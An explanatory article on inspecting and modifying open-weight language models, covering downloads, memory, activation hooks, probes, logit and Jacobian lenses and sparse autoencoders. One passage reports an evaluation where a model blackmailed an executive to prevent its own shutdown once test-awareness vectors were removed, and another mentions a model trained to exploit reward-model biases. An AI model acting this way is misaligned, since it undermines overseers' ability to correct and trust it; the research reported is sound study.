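# Inspecting and Modifying Open-Weight Language Models: Activations, Steering and Fine-Tuning by Users

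## What a user gets with a model's weights

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, usually called weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines and sell access over the internet, which makes those models closed. Besides exchanging messages with a model, a person who has its weights can record the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, change those numbers while it runs, and train it further on their own data. Researchers use this access to study how language models work, and companies use it to fit a model to their products. This access also lets users remove protections that the developer trained into the model.

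"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source" and means only that the weights are public. Most developers of open-weight models keep the training data and code private.

### The contents of a release

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest open-weight models. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, dates the release to 27 July 2026. Moonshot AI's download contains 118 files and takes up 1.56 terabytes (TB), or 1,560 gigabytes (GB). Ninety-six of the files hold the weights and make up almost all of that size. Most of these are about 17 GB each. A 7-kilobyte configuration file describes the model's structure so that software can put the weights in the right places. The download also includes a few short programs that prepare text and images for the model, and a licence.

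Every language model also needs a tokenizer, which uses a fixed vocabulary and a set of rules to split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a number. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries.

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone run, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell K3 free of charge, with conditions only for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

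Most releases leave out the training data, the training code, and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts K3 for its customers, writes "Undisclosed" in its description of the model for the amounts of training text and image data and for how Moonshot collected and labelled them. A user of K3 therefore has the weights but almost no record of how the model was trained, which limits what outsiders can establish about the origin of any behaviour they find.

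### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same general structure, and K3 has 93 of them. If the tokenizer splits the text "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word, the model scores every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the sixth. The prediction comes from the position of the last token, "is", so that is the token to follow through the layers.

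In the first step, the embedding, the model uses the token's number to look up a row in a table. The row is a list of numbers, or vector. In K3 this vector has 7,168 numbers, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description accompanying the weights. At this stage the vector for "is" would be the same in any sentence, so it contains nothing about France.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It compares the query of "is" with the key of every token up to and including "is" by multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the products. It then turns the sums into shares that add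 up to one, with higher sums getting larger shares, weights the value vectors by these shares and adds them up. If "France" gets a large share, much of what attention adds to the stream at "is" comes from "France".

The second addition comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes the result through a simple curved function, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. If *h* is the stream at "is" when it enters a layer, then leaving aside some rescaling the layer computes:

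*u* = *h* + attention(*h* and the vectors of the earlier tokens)

*h*(new) = *u* + feed-forward(*u*)

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' contributions. A user who adds their own vector to inspect or control the model therefore performs the same operation as a layer. K3 departs somewhat from the standard design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's announcement, describes "Attention Residuals", which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas a plain residual stream accumulates them uniformly. Tools that assume a plain stream may need adapting to work on K3.

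After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for each vocabulary entry, which in K3 gives about 160,000 scores. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only three entries, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

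The vectors a model computes as it processes a text are its activations. Unlike the weights, they are computed anew for each text and discarded after use unless someone saves them. Even one vector per layer for a single token of K3 comes to 93 × 7,168, or about 667,000, numbers.

Many of the largest models, including K3, are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, plus two that process every token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (under 4%) are used for any one token. This saves computing time but not memory, because the next token may go to different experts and all of them have to be in memory.

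### Prompt, activations and weights

A user can intervene in this process by changing the prompt, the activations or the weights. Changing the prompt, which is the text that goes in, requires no access to the model's internals. Changing the activations means altering vectors during the calculation, for instance by adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 40. The effect lasts only as long as the user's program keeps applying the change, and the model file on disk stays the same. Changing the weights, by further training or direct editing, produces a new model that the user can save, copy and pass on.

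A typical closed service lets users change only the prompt and a few settings, such as how randomly the model picks tokens. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies training examples and the company runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. This lets the customer change the weights, but only in ways the company allows. Customers of a typical service can't read or change the activations.

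Access to a model's activations depends more on how a person uses the model than on which model it is. Moonshot also sells K3 as an online service, for $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Customers of the service send messages, choose a level of reasoning effort and receive text. The service gives them no more access to K3's activations than they would have to a closed model's, even though K3's weights are public.

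### The memory a model needs

To run a model at a practical speed, a user has to hold its weights in fast memory, usually that of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. The memory needed for the weights is a simple product:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.70 and 0.04, and its scale is 0.1, the software stores the whole numbers 1, −3, 7 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. Three of the four weights are slightly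 off, but the group takes up about a quarter of the space it would at 16 bits.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

These figures leave out working memory, which holds the activations and grows with the length of the text. Training takes several times more memory. Files also tend to be slightly larger than the formula predicts, because the scales take up space and some parts of a model usually keep a higher precision. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of the computation models do while printing meaningless filler tokens, used a 4-bit copy of K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, in which only the selectable experts had 4-bit weights and the rest stayed at 16 bits. Something similar probably explains why the K3 download is 1.56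 TB rather than 1.4 TB.

Anyone can quantize a model after its release, but this loses some accuracy. Moonshot instead trained K3 with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, when a model learns from example answers, so that the weights could adjust to the rounding. For an earlier model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the result of this approach "lossless", which is the developer's own assessment. People who study K3 can examine the 4-bit version that Moonshot released, whereas a person who shrinks a 16-bit release to fit their machine is examining a slightly different model from the one the developer tested.

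People with different hardware thus get very different access from the same public file. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and leave room for other programs, and one with 32 GB can hold the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Their owners can work with the prompt, activations and weights of models of that size in all the ways described above. A developer who rents a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB can run the 27-billion-parameter model at its full 16 bits.

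K3, by contrast, requires the equipment of a company or a well-funded laboratory. NVIDIA tested it on eight of its GB300 processors, each of which would have to hold about 195 GB of the file, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors to run the model efficiently. Professional researchers face hardware limits too. *Reading Between the Dots* used 4-bit copies of both Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, because larger versions would not fit in the available memory.

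### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Users who study open-weight models are studying models somewhat weaker than the best, though the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of K3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

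Such a lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's figures for earlier models, each measured on its release day, range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, with K3 at 95. The method also counts only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

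The research group Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models on its own index, which combines results from many tests, and averages it over several months rather than measuring it on a single day. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open-weight and closed models can be wider on particular skills. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to computer security and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on its own security tasks and estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight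 models.

The smaller figures may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so secret tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

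All these comparisons concern the largest open-weight models, which few people can run themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough for a consumer GPU match the best models of any kind within a year.

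## Recording activations and reading them with probes and lenses

A user can save an activation before the model discards it by attaching a hook to the layer that produces it. A hook is a short function that runs whenever that layer finishes its calculation. PyTorch, the software library most developers use to build language models, passes the layer's output to the hook before the next layer starts. The hook can copy the output without changing it, or return different numbers for the next layer to use.

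*The Hook System*, a manual page for the language-model research library TransformerLens, describes two commands. One runs a prompt and returns the model's predictions together with every activation, each under a name such as "residual stream after block 5". The other runs the prompt with the user's own function, called a hook, attached at a named point. The function can leave the activation unchanged by returning nothing, or replace it by returning an array of numbers of the same shape. Hooks that a user adds by hand stay attached until removed, so a forgotten hook affects every later run.

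Recordings are far larger than the texts they come from. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token and the user saves one layer over 1,000 tokens at 16 bits:

1,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 8,192,000 bytes, or about 8 MB

The text itself takes up about 5 KB, but saving the residual stream after every layer of a 32-layer model takes 262 MB. For a corpus of a billion tokens, one layer takes 8.2 TB and all 32 take 262 TB. Most users therefore pick a layer or two in advance, or save only the vector at the last token of each text. For a million texts, saving that vector from one layer takes 8.2 GB, which fits on a laptop.

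### Software for reading and changing activations

Early versions of TransformerLens used the library's own rewritten copy of each model design. This let the same experiment run on every supported model, but support for new models came late and a rewritten copy could differ from the original. Version 3.0 instead attaches named hook points to the original code from Hugging Face, whose library and website many people use to load open-weight models. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), this covers 48 model designs and 9,000 models. Support for splitting a model across several GPUs was still to come when version 3.0 was released in April.

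With nnsight, a user writes ordinary Python code that refers to any layer's output as if it already existed, and the library runs each line once the model has computed the output it refers to. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three lines of code set three activations in one feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B to 10. This changes the model's completion of "The truth is the" from "truth" to "lie".

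If the user adds one setting, nnsight sends the same code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs and returns only the values the user asked to save. This gives researchers access to the activations of models they could not run themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF after surveying 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

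### Why fast engines hide activations

Companies that serve models to many users run them on inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which generate text much faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Several of the techniques that make these engines fast also prevent hooks from accessing activations.

One technique is the CUDA graph. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's startup time, describes how the engine performs a dummy run when it starts and records the sequence of GPU operations. The GPU later replays this sequence without instructions from Python, so a Python hook never runs. Engines also join tokens from many users' requests into one long list and split long prompts over several passes, so a saved vector doesn't indicate which text it came from. Many engines compute attention in small blocks and never store the full table of attention shares, so users can't copy it. vLLM also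 holds the residual stream as two separate parts, and *VERS* (2026), a study of steering, had to edit their sum.

Copying data out of the GPU is slow as well. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the slowdown on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters while recording seven points in every layer. PyTorch hooks added an average overhead of 47%, nnsight 62%, and the researchers' own tool, DMI-Lib, 3.6%. DMI-Lib includes a copy instruction in the CUDA graph, so the GPU writes the activation to a reserved area of its own memory and carries on while a separate process moves the data to main memory. This works only as long as the connection between the GPU and main memory can move the data fast enough. When the researchers recorded all 325 available points while the model read prompts, the overhead rose to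 between 575% and 726%.

IBM's vLLM-Hook now takes a similar approach. Yu and colleagues found an earlier version five to eight times slower per token than plain vLLM. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe version 1 in *vLLM Hook v1*. It builds its operations into the CUDA graphs, and they call the remaining slowdown small. The user lists layers and token positions in a configuration file. The tool can then save the residual stream, save the queries and keys from which attention can be recomputed, or add a steering vector. One supplied program measures how much of the attention in selected parts of the model goes to the developer's instructions. A low share suggests a prompt injection, meaning text planted to make the model follow someone else's instructions.

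IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes an imaginary bank that uses the tool to find exactly which connections cause a wrong answer. The tool's own description doesn't support this. Ko and colleagues leave the user to find the relevant layers and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) before writing the configuration file.

Another tool built on vLLM, interp-engine, powers Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. It offers 34 points for reading and writing activations, with the same names in every model design. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lin's team also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools. The current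 version of nnsight also works with vLLM.

The largest recording described in detail is of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company's engineers saved one layer's residual stream over 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. At 100 tokens per second, this would have taken about a year. Instead, the engineers modified SGLang and gave the model finished texts to read, which is much faster than having it write because it can process many tokens at once. The model was split across eight GPUs, so they copied each vector just after the GPUs had combined their partial results. Eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, so the job takes two and a half days on eight GPUs or six hours on 80. A company with a moderate budget can record at this scale, but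 most individuals can't.

### Linear probes

A saved activation is a list of numbers with no labels. A linear probe uses it to answer one question chosen in advance, such as whether the statement the model has just read is false. For an activation *h*, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

Here *w* is a list of weights with the same length as *h*, and *w* · *h* is a sum of products, the same operation attention uses to compare a query with a key. The function σ turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. If *h* has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers (4,096 weights plus *b*).

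To train the probe, a user might collect 2,000 statements, label the false ones *y* = 1 and the true ones *y* = 0, and save the activation at the last token of each. A standard optimisation program then finds the *w* and *b* that make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is close to zero when the probability agrees with the label and grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Training takes seconds and doesn't change the language model. A cruder method, which needs no optimisation, sets *w* to the average activation for false statements minus the average for true ones.

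Accuracy on the training statements is almost no evidence that a probe works, because a probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can usually fit 2,000 labels perfectly even if they were assigned at random. The user has to test it on statements it has not seen, preferably on different subjects. If the false statements in the training set are longer, or mostly about geography, the probe may have learned to detect length or subject rather than truth. It also helps to train a simple classifier on the words alone, because if it does equally well, the activations have added nothing.

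Once trained, a probe needs so little compute that it can run on every request. vLLM-Hook includes two programs that apply probes before the model generates its first token. One estimates the probability that the answer will be a hallucination, and the other estimates the probability that an agent's next action will follow an injected instruction.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

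A successful probe shows that an activation contains information, not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore much of the information in the residual stream, and training fits the probe to any direction that predicts the label, whether or not a later layer reads it.

Activation patching tests for use by moving an activation from one run into another. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The user runs the France prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Italy prompt with a hook that replaces one activation with its counterpart from the France run. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information that later layers use to tell the countries apart. A common measure starts from *d*, the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome":

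share restored = (*d* patched − *d* Italy) / (*d* France − *d* Italy)

If *d* is 4 in the France run, −3 in the Italy run and 2.6 after patching, the patch has restored 5.6 / 7, or 80%, of the difference.

The patch has to be small to be informative. If the hook replaces the residual stream at every token after some layer, the remaining layers receive the same input as in the France run and must produce the same output. Researchers therefore replace the vector at one token, or the output of one attention head, and repeat the run for every position. With five tokens and 32 layers, this takes 160 runs. A share near zero is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

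A user can apply the same idea to a probe by changing only what the probe reads. If *h* comes from the Italy run and *h*′ from the France run, the patch is

*h*(new) = *h* + *w* × (*w* · *h*′ − *w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)

The probe now gives the same reading as in the France run, and the part of the activation at right angles to *w* is unchanged. If the model's answer stays the same, the probe has probably found information that the model was not using at that point.

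### The logit lens

A probe requires labelled examples and answers only the question its user thought to ask. A lens requires no labels and gives a ranked list of words. The simplest is the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it had already come out of the last layer:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

*U* is the matrix of vocabulary vectors that the model uses in its last step, and norm is the rescaling it applies just before that step. Both are included in the download, so anyone with the weights can apply the logit lens immediately.

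The method works well in the last layers. In earlier layers it often returns nonsense, because layers can move information from one direction to another. The direction that represents "spider" halfway through the model may not be the one that *U* maps to "spider" at the end.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a lens that corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an activation affects the model's final vectors. If raising one number at layer 40 by a tiny amount raises some number in the final vector by 0.3 times that amount, the rate is 0.3. The table of all such rates is called a Jacobian. It depends on the text, so they average it over 1,000 prompts, over every token *t* where the change could occur, and over that token and all later ones,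 *t*′:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* *h*))

Each layer has its own *J*. If the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, *J* has 16.8 million and takes up 34 MB at 16 bits each. Replacing *J* with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. *J* is averaged over prompts because a single prompt would show how the model uses an activation in that text, while the average shows which words the activation generally makes more likely, now or later. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps before it.

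The Jacobian lens can show such steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49. Readouts from the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and those from the last few showed little except the next token. The researchers still consider the logit lens useful, though less reliable in earlier layers. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts, while the logit lens showed neither.

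### Swaps, injections and ablations

The words a readout lists might play no part in the model's answer, a weakness that probes share. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words affect the answer by editing activations. Each vocabulary entry has a vector at each layer, which is a row of *U* × *J*. To swap one word for another, they measured how much of each word's vector the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

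For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate word, here the animal, took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal before it retrieves the number. If the "spider" vector had worked simply because it contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

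The same edit worked across questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 made the expected answer rank first, and 101 did so when the edit was applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the readout before the swap, and number swaps succeeded least often. The lens therefore finds directions that the model uses, but it misses many.

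In another experiment relevant to probes, the researchers built a vector for each concept by subtracting average activations, without using the lens. They split each vector into the part that a few lens vectors could rebuild and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item the model had silently chosen: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer first |
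|---|---|---|
| The words' lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the separately built vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |

The lens part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the two-step questions. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from bringing the concept back into the lens part at later layers, the remainder's figure fell from 28% to 6%. Most of what a probe reads about a concept may have little to do with how the model reasons with it.

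In the injection experiments, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the tokens of the user's message, the model reported lightning only at the appropriate place in its reply. It named the added concept in most trials. The researchers then switched off 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, chosen because they copy lens vectors from one token to another. The reporting rate fell from 54% to 9%, whereas switching off random heads did not lower it.

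In the ablation experiments, researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores hardly changed on MMLU, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. Sonnet 4.5's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on math word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

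Information can appear in the lens readout without affecting the task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in its activations made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Despite the same swap, it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks.

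Ablation can also show what a model's good behaviour on a test depends on. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails. After the vectors for such words were removed, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model still refused in the other 167, so its refusals did not depend only on recognising the test.

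### Use on open models and limits

All these figures come from Claude models, whose weights are closed, so outsiders can apply the method to other models but cannot repeat the experiments on the same ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, links to the code and to a demonstration on open-weight models, hosted on Neuronpedia. In the demonstration, a Qwen model answers the spider question correctly, with "spiders" at the top of its readout. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its staff found that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and work better over fewer layers.

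These are examples that worked, reported without success rates. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large models and do not know how well their findings hold for small ones. Anyone using the lens on an 8-billion-parameter model should therefore test swaps on questions with known answers before relying on the readouts.

The lens can only show concepts that have their own entry in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and many ideas have no short name. Methods that describe an activation in sentences avoid this problem but take much more compute. The readout also doesn't show how its words relate to each other, and some readouts make no sense to people. A behaviour that training has made automatic may not appear in the readout.

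In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe more limits. They helped develop the theory that the brain has a "global workspace", a small shared store of information that many of the brain's processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the lens vectors as something similar. Dehaene and Naccache are not entirely independent of Anthropic's team, because the two groups exchanged drafts and the team added experiments in response.

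In the theory, information either enters the workspace fully or stays out. Dehaene and Naccache think this has not yet been fully demonstrated for language models. Anthropic added a test in which it blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the model's depth they switched sharply to one country or the other. This supports the theory for one kind of input. In general, whether a word counts as present depends on a cut-off that the user chooses, such as the top 10 or the top 25.

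The estimated capacity of about 25 active lens vectors at once is high compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. The researchers suspect that several vectors often describe one idea, and an experiment with word lists supports this. After the model had read a few animal names, its readouts included nearly all 80 animals on the list, most of which it had not read yet. With unrelated words, only about six appeared at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. A long readout can therefore reflect a single topic and include words that have not appeared in the text.

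According to Dehaene and Naccache, the brain's workspace has its own specialised neurons. The lens vectors share the same numbers in the residual stream with everything else the model represents. Every readout requires the whole vector, so a user cannot save storage by recording only the relevant numbers. Their last objection is that brain activity can sustain a thought over time through feedback loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. An idea carries over to the next token only if attention retrieves it from earlier positions or the model has written it down, so a user who wants to follow an idea through a text has to record activations at every token.

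## Breaking activations into features and putting them into words

Probes can detect only properties chosen in advance, and lenses can describe activations only in single words. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of properties from patterns in millions of recorded activations. More recent tools use language models to describe activations in whole sentences.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

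A neuron is one of the outputs of the curved function in a layer's feed-forward part. Many neurons become active in several apparently unrelated kinds of text. One might respond to both dates and legal citations. Because such neurons don't seem to stand for a single property, it is hard to read the model's state from a list of the active ones.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more properties than it has numbers, so it gives each property a direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. Suppose it has two numbers for three properties:

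A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for a property is the dot product of its direction and the activation. If only B is present, the readings are about −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, and setting the negative readings to zero correctly leaves only B. If B and C are both present, the activation is (−1, 0), and the readings for B and C are only 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works as long as few properties are present at once. An observer can learn little from the activation's first number alone, because all three properties change it. An activation with thousands of numbers has room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

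Neurons are still more useful than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that accounting for a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated texts may also be following a broader pattern that people have not recognised. This idea comes from Cammarata, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) starts from it.

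### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that a user trains on activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list *f* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = keep(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

The function "keep" sets most entries to zero, and each column of *W*dec is the direction of one feature. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

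loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*)

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of this loss and gives each feature its own learned threshold, below which the feature's strength counts as zero.

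*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, applied a simpler method, the top-k rule, to language models. The encoder keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This makes the second term of the loss unnecessary and lets the user set the number of active features directly.

As a small example, take an activation of four numbers, a dictionary of six features and *k* = 2. The activation is (4.4, 3.9, 1.5, 0.3), and the encoder computes six scores: 5, 2, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4 and −1. The top-k rule keeps the first two. If their directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) for "France" and (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) for "capital cities", and *b*dec is zero, the decoder computes

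5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 4.0, 1.6, 0)

The errors are 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, so the loss is 0.15. "France" contributes 3 to the first number and "capital cities" contributes 1.2, which nobody could tell from the 4.4 alone.

Real dictionaries leave a larger remainder. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure that uses zeroed activations as its baseline, but zeroing does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well.

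The missing part may also matter more than its size suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a small component of an activation can have a large effect on behaviour. Anthropic found the same in its swaps with lens vectors.

Part of the dictionary usually goes unused. In Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of features were "dead", meaning they had not activated once in 10 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says one reason is that once some features cover the common patterns, there is little left for the others to improve. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead features to 7%, partly by adding a loss term that trains them to rebuild whatever the active ones missed.

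### How features get their labels

An SAE identifies its features only by number. To label them, researchers collect passages in which a feature is strongly active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. McDougall and colleagues check a label by giving it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and asking which ones activate the feature. Rarely active features scored slightly better on this test than frequently active ones.

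Automatic labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high under an earlier method, which mostly rewarded labels for covering the cases where the feature was active and barely penalized them for covering cases where it wasn't. A user who trusted the label would wrongly expect the feature to activate on "bus stop".

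Other labels fail to capture what a feature does. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that an automatic labeller called "citation numbers", but that predicted the next token would be "8". The labeller had used only the tokens where the feature was active, not the ones that followed. Neuronpedia's newer method also gives the labeller the following tokens and the words that the feature makes more likely.

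### Split, missing and unstable features

Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations from few features, so the features it learns aren't always the concepts a person would list. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes dictionaries with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation, and with one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

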